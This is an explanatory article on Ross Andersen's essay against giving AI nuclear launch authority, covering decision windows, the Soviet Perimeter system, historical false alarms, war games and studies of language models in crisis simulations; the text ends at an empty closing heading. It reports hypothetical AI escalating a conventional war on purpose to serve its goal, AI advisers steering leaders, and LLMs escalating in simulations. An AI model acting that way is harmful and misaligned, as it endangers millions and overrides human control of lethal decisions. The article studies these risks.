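# Ross Andersen's "Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes"

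## What the essay argues

*Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* is an essay by Ross Andersen, a staff writer and former deputy editor at The Atlantic, which published it online on 2 May 2023 and in its June 2023 print issue. Andersen opens with the doomsday scenarios that had filled the internet since ChatGPT's release about five months earlier. He thinks many of them are fanciful, but he says the gradual movement of AI into the command of nuclear weapons takes less imagination, because armed forces have arguably begun it already. He argues that nuclear powers will be increasingly tempted to let machines decide on a launch, that giving in would be more dangerous than resisting, and that states should agree by treaty never to do it.

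### What a nuclear command system does

A nuclear-armed state has to learn that an attack is under way, inform its leaders, and get their orders to the crews who would carry them out, possibly after the first warheads have landed. The people, sensors, computers and links that do this make up its nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, the peace-studies scholar Michael Klare (2020) says the American system includes the satellites and radars that watch for launches, the satellites and ground stations that relay messages, the missile launch sites, and the command centres from which leaders direct them. Early warning, which detects and tracks missile launches, is therefore part of NC3, and this creates a problem for Andersen's remedy.

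A second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first nuclear attack. If two enemies can each count on a second strike, neither gains by attacking first, since the attacker would be destroyed too. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, and Andersen credits it with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of a third world war. It depends on command as much as on weapons, because surviving missiles are no deterrent if no one can order their launch. An attacker might therefore try a "decapitation" strike, which kills the leadership or cuts its communications before it can order retaliation.

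### The shrinking decision window

In Andersen's account, the motive for automation is time pressure. A leader has a decision window between the detection of an incoming attack and the last moment to order retaliation, and he describes this window as shrinking in stages.

In the early Cold War, the danger came from bombers. They flew slowly, their crews could turn back on command, and a line of radars across the Canadian High Arctic, Greenland and Iceland gave a president an hour or more of warning. That left time to talk to the Kremlin, try to shoot the planes down and, failing that, order a full response. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly into space and then fall towards their targets, cut the flight to under 30 minutes. Both superpowers launched satellites to detect the heat of a missile launch and so preserve as much of that time as they could. Submarines near an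 enemy's coast halved the time again, to 15 minutes or fewer; Andersen pictures one off Delaware, 180 miles from the White House. Hypersonic missiles, he writes, could halve it once more, which would leave about seven minutes. Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, two American advocates of automated retaliation, had already estimated the present time at roughly six minutes, according to the newsletter item *Can AI Wage War?*.

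Most of Andersen's figures are flight times, and the usable window is shorter because officers have to judge the signal, someone may have to wake the president, and the order has to travel. But missing the window would not disarm the United States. Andersen concedes that some American forces, especially submarines, would most likely survive a first wave. He claims only that a shorter window makes decapitation slightly more tempting, and that even a slight increase in temptation may lead states to want an automatic backstop. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also ties AI's effect on stability fundamentally to second-strike capabilities. If that is right, a country with a small or exposed arsenal should be more tempted to automate than the United States is.

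The hypersonic step is the weakest in the sequence. "Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and ICBMs already fly that fast, as Klare (2023) points out in *Assessing the Dangers*. The newer weapons differ in their path. A rocket carries a glide vehicle to great height, and the vehicle then drops back into the upper atmosphere and steers as it glides, with the air slowing it all the way. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, modelled intercontinental flights of a glider based on an American test vehicle and a ballistic warhead of equal mass, launched on identical rockets. The glider arrived a little sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc, but later than one on a "depressed" trajectory, a flatter and shorter path that the same rocket can fly. A glider that starts at six kilometres per second loses half its speed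 over 6,000 kilometres. A hypersonic weapon can also take a longer route. In a Chinese test of July 2021, which Aerospace America describes from a Pentagon report, an ICBM carrying a glide vehicle covered about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes.

The window also depends on when sensors detect the weapon. A low glider stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is within a few hundred kilometres. Satellites can detect it much earlier because they sense heat. The rocket that launches a glider is as visible as an ICBM's, and friction with the air then heats the glider to well over a thousand degrees. Tracy and Wright calculate that America's older warning satellites could detect a typical long-range glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three-quarters of its maximum range, and that the newer ones could detect it for nearly all of it. The estimate for the newer satellites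 is based on a hypothetical detector, since little about the real one is public. The two researchers conclude that these weapons are unlikely to meaningfully reduce a defender's response time.

Other sources are less reassuring. According to Scientific American's *Hypersonic Weapons Can’t Hide from New Eyes in Space*, the Pentagon can detect the launch but then loses the glider until late in its flight, which leaves defences little or no time to stop it. A 2026 paper from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, also states that radar can hardly track gliders continuously, and links this to the growing reliance on satellites in lower orbits. The sources disagree about tracking, but none disputes that satellites detect the launch, which is when the warning time begins. Losing track of the glider mainly makes it harder to intercept, but could also leave a president knowing that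 something is coming without knowing where it will land.

Warning time does shrink sharply when the launcher is close. Klare's 2020 article describes missiles for regional wars that could arrive in as little as five minutes. Some can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so the defender has to guess which. The problem comes from short range and ambiguity, and a fast ballistic missile creates it just as a glider does.

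Andersen was also out of date when he wrote that Russia and China wanted hypersonic missiles to carry nuclear warheads "eventually". Russia had already deployed its nuclear-armed Avangard glider, as Wright and Tracy (2023) noted in *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1* three months before the essay came out. They also cite a description of the Kinzhal, which Russia has fired at Ukraine, as an air-launched ballistic missile with fins.

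His argument holds despite these corrections. He says that 15 minutes is frighteningly little time for a considered decision, even if nobody builds another new missile. A leader who believes that decision time is shrinking may also turn to automation, whether or not the physics supports that belief. Tracy and Wright trace the inflated claims partly to the organisations that develop the weapons and need support for them, so the belief may well persist after the claims have been refuted.

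### Four ways to a nuclear war

Andersen describes four ways AI could lead to nuclear war. He discusses them together, but they require delegating very different amounts of decision-making to AI and are easier to judge separately.

The title refers to giving a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership was lost, is a rough precedent, and McGiffin and Lowther proposed an American version with AI in 2019. Andersen does not expect a president to hand over the codes soon. He imagines military AI performing well for a decade or several decades, and a government then letting it operate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in a crisis. A new president might even load instructions into it on his first day and let it improvise to some extent. The outcome would then depend on how the machine interpreted its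 goal, and a change in weapons or defences might alter its behaviour abruptly.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rejects the premise, arguing that political leaders are too confident in themselves to surrender the most important decision of their lives or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That seems right in ordinary circumstances. It is less convincing in the situation that worries Andersen, where the leader expects to be dead or cut off within minutes and the alternatives to the machine are a missile officer's guess or no retaliation from the silos.

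A machine without any authority could still start a war by reporting an attack that is not happening. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook glittering clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Today's image-recognition software is more sophisticated, Andersen writes, but its workings are often mysterious, and it might "hallucinate" missiles if it encountered an atmospheric effect missing from its training data. Klare's 2020 article adds that machine learning needs examples, and apart from the two bombs dropped on Japan there are no real cases of nuclear attack to learn from. This shortage probably matters more for software that infers an imminent attack from troop movements or radio traffic than for software that detects rocket plumes, because satellites have observed many launches. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating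 Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, writes that machine learning could offset human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that the technology's flaws, if nobody addresses them, could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

Andersen next worries about AI advising the president. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, may one day write a running account of a crisis for the president. If that account goes beyond the number and position of approaching missiles to what the enemy probably intends, it becomes advice, and its wording will influence a president who has only minutes to decide, even if nobody asks for a recommendation. Andersen allows that such advisers might prove excellent. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.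 Klare cites a 2018 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, according to which commanders would probably rate an AI's suggestions as highly as those of human advisers, or higher. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, similarly argues that the dangers of military AI persist with a "human in the loop". A rule about who may launch nuclear weapons would not prevent this influence, because a persuasive adviser does not change who holds formal authority.

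In the last scenario, an AI running a conventional war might try a gambit that escalates the conflict so far and so fast that a panicked government launches nuclear weapons. The AI might also create such a situation deliberately if nuclear use served its goal. Andersen calls these possibilities far-flung, and they assume a much larger role for AI than it had in 2023, when, by his account, its part in command was largely limited to sifting intelligence. The Pentagon's plans lend the idea some support. Klare quotes General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 2020 that NC3 was "intertwined" with Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a project to gather data from sensors across the armed services and pass it to combat units at machine speed. Reports from a conventional battle could therefore become part of the assessment of a nuclear threat.

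Two months after Andersen's essay, Klare's *The Future of AI Is War* (2023), also published by ZNetwork as *AI versus AI*, described a scenario in which JADC2 orders the bombardment of bases in China, China strikes back, and the system responds with tactical nuclear weapons. Andersen's scenario is easier to believe because it requires only a frightened human at the end of the chain, rather than a machine with nuclear weapons at its disposal.

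### The flash war

All four dangers grow if rivals automate together. Andersen expects them to, because a country that puts AI into its command system gives others a reason to follow, if only to keep their deterrent credible. He borrows Klare's idea of a "flash war", by analogy with a stock-market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms react to one another and prices collapse within minutes.

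In Andersen's example, an American AI listening to submarines in the South China Sea misinterprets their movements as the prelude to a nuclear attack and begins preparing a counterstrike. A Chinese AI detects the preparations and starts readying its own launch platforms. Each side's precautions reinforce the other's fears, and the two sides escalate into a major nuclear war.

Klare's 2020 version is more general, with no mention of the South China Sea, and in one respect more careful. It starts with China, Russia and the United States all automating their NC3 without telling one another what they have installed, a condition Andersen leaves out. Each country's assessment software may then mistake the other side's moves for signs of an imminent attack. Other computers order preparatory steps for retaliation, the adversary's computers do the same, and the cycle speeds up. For most of the cycle,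 the machines need only the power to raise alert levels and ready forces, which a government might delegate far more casually than the power to launch.

The idea predates Klare, whose 2023 report attributes the warning to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre set it out in Foreign Policy in 2018, where he also pointed out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers regulators gave markets to halt trading when a price moves too quickly. He wants an equivalent for military systems that would prevent machines from taking extreme steps without authenticated human approval. But a government, unlike an exchange that can stop every trader at once, can install a breaker only on its own side, and it may hesitate to do so if it suspects that the enemy has not.

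American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* argues that AI tools in NC3 themselves shorten the decision time that automation is meant to protect, because machines finish complicated tasks in seconds and the fear of losing quickly encourages a rapid response.

### The experts behind the argument

Andersen relies on a handful of people:

- Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, supplies a crisis game in which many players wanted to automate nuclear launch.
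- Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther supply the case for an American dead hand; Andersen accepts their account of the decision window and rejects their solution.
- Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, supplies an enthusiast's doubt: nuclear command is the one area where he would "pause".
- Michael Klare supplies the flash war.

Two of these sources, Klare and Shanahan, are less independent than they look. Klare relates in his 2023 report that he asked the question that prompted Shanahan's remark, at a Georgetown University conference in September 2019. Shanahan's full answer also supports Andersen less than the short quotation does. He flatly rejected McGiffin and Lowther's proposal, but he based his general caution on the immaturity of the technology and asked for "a lot of time to test and evaluate". That is an argument for waiting,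 whereas Andersen wants a permanent ban. Andersen cites no expert for the scenarios of the AI adviser and the battlefield commander, which are his own extrapolation.

### The treaty

Andersen proposes "a global agreement to forever keep AI out of nuclear command and control". His model is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in the early 1990s, the first of a series that cut the two countries' arsenals to less than a quarter of their former size. He does not think a deal is near. Russia had announced in February 2023 that it would suspend its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, and he hopes for an agreement in some future "moment of relative peace". That moment is no closer now. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, count nine nuclear-armed states and say the arms control agreements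 of past decades have collapsed.

Andersen acknowledges that states can break any treaty and that inspectors would find this one particularly hard to verify, because AI development needs no missile silos or uranium-enrichment plants. He hopes for a strong taboo against automating the decision, which he thinks may be the best option available. He also makes a more basic moral argument that does not depend on machines being worse judges than people: "If errors are to deliver us into nuclear war, let them be our errors."

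The ban's scope poses a difficulty. Earlier in the essay, Andersen writes that AI's processing powers are "already being put to good use" in America's early-alert systems, though he immediately adds that this carries serious risks. Those systems are part of NC3, so his treaty, read literally, would ban a use of AI that he has praised. It would also have to define how much existing automation counts as AI, since launch-detection radars have long had some built in. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the present warning systems semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees possible gains in maintenance and operational planning, alongside significant risks. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*,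 from September 2026, describes the integration as already under way without the safety frameworks to manage it.

Andersen may have meant only a ban on machines that decide to launch. His title refers to the codes, and his closing lines object to ceding "the gravest of all decisions", which suggests this narrower reading. States could accept such a ban more easily, and it would not affect the warning satellites. But it also would not address a false alarm or a persuasive AI adviser, since either can do damage without launch authority. A ban on all AI in NC3 would cover both, but it would also remove whatever help AI gives in telling a real attack from a false one. Neither ban would restrict an AI that commands only conventional forces.

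## Automatic retaliation and false alarms since the Cold War

Perimeter, a Soviet system, is the closest any state has come to the machine that Andersen wants to ban. It was meant to get launch orders to nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Andersen describes it as wholly automatic. In his account, if a command centre outside Moscow lost contact with the Kremlin during a crisis, a machine would check for flashes and radioactivity above the capital, and if it found them, it would launch every remaining Soviet missile at the United States. According to several other accounts, which draw on Russian interviews and documents, a person would make the final decision.

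### How Perimeter worked

Blair (1993) revealed the system to the public in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a New York Times article. In his account, the general staff, the top military body, starts the process during a crisis by sending a radio station near Moscow a message that contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles and authorizes the station to act without further orders. Electronic devices there monitor the link to the general staff and watch for nuclear explosions nearby. If the link breaks and the devices register explosions, the system composes a launch order that includes the codes and transmits it through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets launch automatically and broadcast the order for about half an hour to the missile fields along their path, where the missiles can fire without help from their crews.

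In November 1984 American intelligence tracked what looked like an ordinary pair of missile tests. In fact, a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site had relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The exercise proved that the relay worked, but it reveals less about who or what would have given the order in a war, because no leader had died and no bomb had gone off.

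Blair thought that order was almost fully automatic and needed a small team only for "certain mechanical procedures". David Hoffman, an American journalist and author of *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, gives the team a larger role. In an article in West Hawaii Today (2012), he calls Perimeter "partially automatic" and says that a handful of duty officers in deeply buried concrete bunkers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. The article is a tribute to Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel assigned to perfect the system before it entered service in 1985. The Independent's review of the book, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, distinguishes two projects that Andersen treats as one. Soviet leaders considered a version in which computers would order retaliation without human control, but dropped it. They instead built Perimeter, which relied on "relatively junior duty officers".

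Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, has documentary evidence for the same distinction. His *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, a Communist Party official responsible for military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had given adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which leaders would switch on in a crisis after notifying the adversary. He would have had little reason to complain if such a system was going on duty at the time.

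According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leaders and the general staff's central post. Podvig does not know how much freedom the officers at that post had. He concludes from the documents that the automatic mode lacked support among the leadership and never operated, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

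These accounts are less independent than their number suggests. Yarynich shared details of Perimeter with Blair, he knew Hoffman, and Podvig cites his book. Belyakov's paper is the best evidence, because it dates from the time and its author had no reason to play down automation. Given that paper, Andersen's version is probably wrong on the point that matters most to him. A human did make the last decision, but the designers had arranged the setting to produce one answer. A junior officer in a sealed bunker, with confirmed explosions overhead, no contact with Moscow and authorisation already given, would have had little reason to refuse.

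Perimeter apparently still exists. Andersen reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and that a former leader of those forces said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". That former leader was Viktor Yesin, who had headed the missile forces' main staff in the mid-1990s, according to a news report translated in the Russian Defense Policy blog's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. Yesin also said that Perimeter could launch only missiles that survived an enemy first strike, and that few would survive. The same blog relays a retired colonel's claim that Russia took the system off duty in 1995, which is hard to reconcile with what either general said about its status. Neither general explained what triggers it today.

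### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019, Curtis McGiffin, then an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology, and Adam Lowther, then at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, published an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. In Andersen's summary, they argued that the shrinking decision window could leave a president unable to order retaliation in time, so the United States should back up its deterrent with an AI able to make launch decisions at the speed of computation.

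Perimeter is a poor model for a machine that has to beat the decision window. It waited for nuclear explosions, so it had no need to be fast, and a false warning caused by a cloud could not have made it fire. The faster machine must act before the warheads land, on warning data alone, and would be vulnerable to every error in those data. An American version that also waited for explosions would be safer, but computing speed would then add very little.

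O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply in the same journal, accepted that Russia was fielding new and threatening weapons but insisted that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The obvious objection to McGiffin and Lowther is that surviving submarines can retaliate hours or days after the window has closed, as Andersen concedes.

A submarine still needs an order, as the two men could point out. Perimeter addressed that problem, but a machine is not the only solution. Blair wrote that American commanders had long held authority to order retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and he presumed in 1993 that they still did. They are dangerous too, since an officer may misjudge or exceed his authority, but they show that the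 United States met the threat of decapitation for decades without a launch algorithm.

Soviet planning supports the broader claim that a state confident in its second strike has less reason to automate dangerously. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders with that expectation could wait for proof of an attack. They still worried about decapitation, so they automated much of the delivery of the launch order but not the decision to launch.

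Such confidence may not last. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that could reliably find submerged submarines and mobile launchers would undermine trust in a second strike and increase the incentive to strike first. He thinks adding automated launch would make this worse. If he is right, the submarine objection is strong only as long as the submarines stay hidden.

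Shanahan, who had already rejected an American dead hand in 2019, writes that the launch decision must remain "a distinctly human responsibility" because machines cannot replicate moral judgement, common sense or an understanding of context. This is close to Andersen's moral argument, but Shanahan sees more difficulty in AI that influences the decision without making it, and he spends most of his article on that problem. He regards automated launch as a well-understood risk that states can prohibit fairly easily.

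### The alarm of September 1983

The case against trusting machines to warn of nuclear attack relies heavily on an incident on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the new Oko early-warning satellites. An alarm reported a missile launch from the United States, and further alarms brought the number of reported launches to five.

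Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the likely cause. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up, and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could line up. High clouds then reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, where it registered as the hot gases of a rocket. As different clouds caught the light, the computer registered further launches.

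Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. His briefings had led him to expect a massive American attack, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. He also doubted that the United States would attack out of the blue, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable. Ground radars had detected nothing either, though this should have counted for little, since they gave at most 15 minutes' warning of missiles that take almost 30 to arrive. He reported the alarm as false.

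Andersen's claim that this alone averted catastrophe is stronger than the evidence supports. Petrov could neither launch anything nor prevent a launch. His job was to pass an assessment up the chain, and the computer seems to have sent the alarm to the general staff before he had made one. The early-warning army's command post, the Air Defence Forces and the general staff all ranked above him, and Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was preparing to treat the alarm as real. If they had, the most drastic step they could have taken was to issue the preliminary command, after which Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig therefore judges that a catastrophic outcome was extremely unlikely. This is a change of emphasis, since an article that carried his name twenty-five years earlier called the incident "all but disastrous". The later paper is much more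 detailed about how Soviet command worked.

Petrov still deserves credit for contradicting a computer its designers trusted, during a very tense autumn, without knowing what his superiors would do if he said nothing. But much of the safety that night came from a policy of waiting, which Russia's published doctrine has since loosened. The 2020 version allows nuclear use after receiving reliable data on a missile launch, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that actual procedure has changed less than the text. If procedure has loosened too, a false alarm today would be more dangerous than Petrov's.

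### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American operators had false alarms too, with quite different causes. On 9 November 1979, someone at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, mistakenly loaded an exercise tape into the live computer system. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled in a memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, sat alone that night and did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour.

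The false alarms of June 1980 reveal more about how people react to warnings. Podvig (2023) reconstructs them from declassified records in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. Other displays then showed different numbers, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. According to a Senate report, every command post thought the data were false. Yet 24 minutes into the incident the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later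 the fault returned, and the crews started their engines again.

A 47-cent chip had been inserting the digit 2 into a message that NORAD sent out constantly to test its circuits. Officers at the command centres could see data directly from some of the satellites and radars, and those data showed no attack, but the officers still gave weight to the display. This was automation bias, decades before anyone proposed putting a neural network in the system. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He asks readers to imagine a situation report generated by sophisticated AI in place of the random numbers. A telephone call to NORAD would not settle whether the report was correct if nobody there knew how the software had produced it.

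Other incidents support the case for human operators. In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically ordered about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the rest recognised the mistake. Podvig thinks the unreliability of Soviet equipment helped, because operators had learned to distrust it. The Americans also had practice in assessing warnings. Their command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year over missile detections in 1979 and 1980, and classed fewer than 100 a year as possible threats to North America.

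This record does not prove that people can be trusted to catch a machine's errors. All the known alarms were false, so an officer who disbelieved every warning would have been right each time, and no one has ever had to recognise a real attack. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles might have failed against a decapitation strike, which could begin with very few. The record is also skewed towards cases that ended well, because a fatal misjudgement would have left few people alive to document it. There are too few cases to estimate how often human officers err, or to compare them with software that nobody had built.

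### AI in warning and command now

How far AI has entered nuclear forces depends partly on what counts as AI. Rautenbach notes that automation and basic forms of AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades. The answer is different for modern machine learning. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Yet he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Cotton told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority. The two statements are compatible only under the thin distinction that AI can speed up a decision without counting as part of the decision procedure.

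*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon's work on AI included cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Scharre and Depp also say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that the Pentagon has used AI in intelligence and planning for operations in Iran. This fits better with Shanahan's expectation that AI will reach nuclear decisions indirectly, through conventional systems that feed information into them, than with Andersen's picture of AI moving up the chain of command towards the launch decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more networks connect to them or could do so.

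There is a serious case that AI would make warning safer. Shanahan, though cautious, lists better early warning and more consistent tracking among its possible stabilising effects. Software trained to recognise sunlit clouds from many angles might well have rejected the false signal of 1983. The 1979 alarm would have been harder, because an exercise tape is designed to look like an attack, and a good classifier might have confirmed it. A rule that compared the display with the sensors would have been enough to catch the 1980 chip failure without AI. The Soviet Union apparently relied on a similarly simple remedy after 1983. It dedicated another satellite to watching the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

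Scarce training data limit the benefit. By 2000, Russia had gathered more than 15 years of observations of misleading natural phenomena, which Forden and colleagues called an enviable database for designing future warning networks, but such a record covers only what has already happened. The Soviet military formally accepted Oko in December 1982, and the 1983 false alarm came at the system's first autumn equinox in regular service, when the sun reached a position that the designers had not allowed for. A model trained on past observations could also misread conditions that are missing from its data.

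Better software could also weaken the habit of doubt that helped Petrov. If an AI system gave one false alarm in ten years where the old one gave several a year, its operators would have good reason to trust it and would be less likely to question that one false alarm. The change in total risk would depend on how much rarer false alarms became and how much more readily people believed them, and nobody has measured either for nuclear warning crews.

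Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. An analyst might use a language model for a routine assessment, and its output might then pass unlabeled into nuclear planning. Keating told Lawfare that several former heads of Strategic Command were adamant about keeping a human in the loop, but such assurances about launch authority do not address this problem. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of these indirect effects to start now, because there may be no time to ask in a real crisis.

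## War games and machine-learning experiments

Andersen uses Jacquelyn Schneider's 2018 war game to show how people might choose between an automatic launch system and possibly no retaliation at all, a choice that no government has reported its leader facing in a real crisis. As he describes the game, the American president and cabinet learn that an enemy is considering a nuclear first strike and has a cyberweapon that could cut them off from their own nuclear forces. Many players wanted to automate the launch.

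### Schneider's crisis game

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer published the game's results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), three months after the essay. The 580 players formed 115 teams, which explains Andersen's statement that people had played the game 115 times. He describes the players as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. They did include a former head of state, but 18 per cent were students or at entry level, and only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise.

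The setting was also more abstract than Andersen's West Wing basement. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear neighbour in a dispute over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour took control of the region and hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded and considered a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly varied whether the team had a cyberweapon that could block the neighbour's nuclear launches, and whether the neighbour had one that could block the team's. Andersen mentions only the neighbour's weapon.

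| Who had the cyberweapon | Teams on nuclear alert, first scenario | Teams using nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the enemy | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81 per cent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons, and all of those teams had the cyberweapon. The researchers concluded that confidence in one's own cyberweapon was more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. Many players whose launch system was vulnerable said the vulnerability had made them more cautious, because they doubted their own weapons would work.

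As Schneider had feared, many teams responded to the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower commanders or by automating the launch. The article doesn't count these teams or separate the two responses, so it doesn't show how common automation was. The orders it quotes are brief and often ambiguous. One team would "emphasize dead hand orders", and another would bring its command system "to an autonomous level". A third would announce that every nuclear site had "[autonomic] authority" to retaliate, which could mean machines or officers acting alone. None of these orders mentions AI. Andersen concedes that players rarely explained how their automation would work, or whether anyone could install it before the crisis ended.

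A three-hour game cannot settle such questions. To make the teams comparable, the researchers gave them no live opponent and had them make one set of decisions per scenario. They also made the cyberweapon far more effective than they thought a real one was likely to be, to test the worst case. The game is good evidence that people who fear losing contact with their forces find automation attractive, but it doesn't show how likely a real cabinet would be to order it.

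### Would a leader give up the decision?

Besides the self-confidence of politicians, AI Frontiers gives other reasons why no leader would hand over a launch decision. Armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear strikes because planners usually choose the targets in advance, whereas a conventional campaign involves finding and re-attacking thousands of moving targets. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so an elected leader who proposed automated launch could expect to lose office. Authoritarian rulers guard their authority even more closely. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions, though a secret launch system would probably not appear in published requests.

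The claim that leaders would refuse to build an automatic system is about peacetime, when building one would take years of funding, engineering and political support. Schneider's teams gave their orders in the middle of a crisis and did not have to pay for or build anything. A real president who wanted automation at that point could use it only if a predecessor had already built it. The game is therefore weak evidence against the claim, but it does suggest that a cabinet losing contact with its forces might use a system that already existed.

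Leaders' self-confidence may also be less of an obstacle to automation than AI Frontiers assumes, because a leader can regard automation as a way of enforcing his own decision. Adam Lowther, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal for an American dead hand, made this case to Hirsh (2025) in an interview for the Politico article *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. He proposed that the president work through scenarios in advance and program the system with his choices, which it would carry out if it lost contact with him. A confident president might like that idea, but the Soviet precedent suggests otherwise, since Soviet leaders apparently considered full automation and dropped it while still preparing for their own deaths.

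Even a leader who would never follow a machine against his own judgement may let its advice shape that judgement. Schneider told Hirsh that she had heard senior American commanders ask for an AI that would draw on war-game results and tell them the solution in a crisis. She fears that under time pressure they will find it easier to accept a suggestion than to challenge it.

### Language models as players

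If commanders do take such advice, it matters what the models tend to recommend. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which Schneider co-wrote with Rivera and colleagues, tested this by putting five LLMs in charge of invented countries. The team ran each model through ten simulations of each of three scenarios, with eight countries in every simulation. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the whole simulation. Extreme actions were rare, and most of the increases in escalation from start to finish were not statistically significant.

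Schneider was almost certainly describing these games when she told Hirsh that "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a reference to the Cold War general known for his enthusiasm for nuclear bombing. The remark is stronger than her study's figures justify. She suspects that the models escalate because they imitate their training texts, and scholars write much more about escalation than about wars that did not happen. But she says nobody really knows the cause.

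Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), added human players for comparison, using a crisis between the United States and China. LLMs and national security experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models differed systematically from the experts on the rest, and they also differed from one another. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just list actions.

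### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

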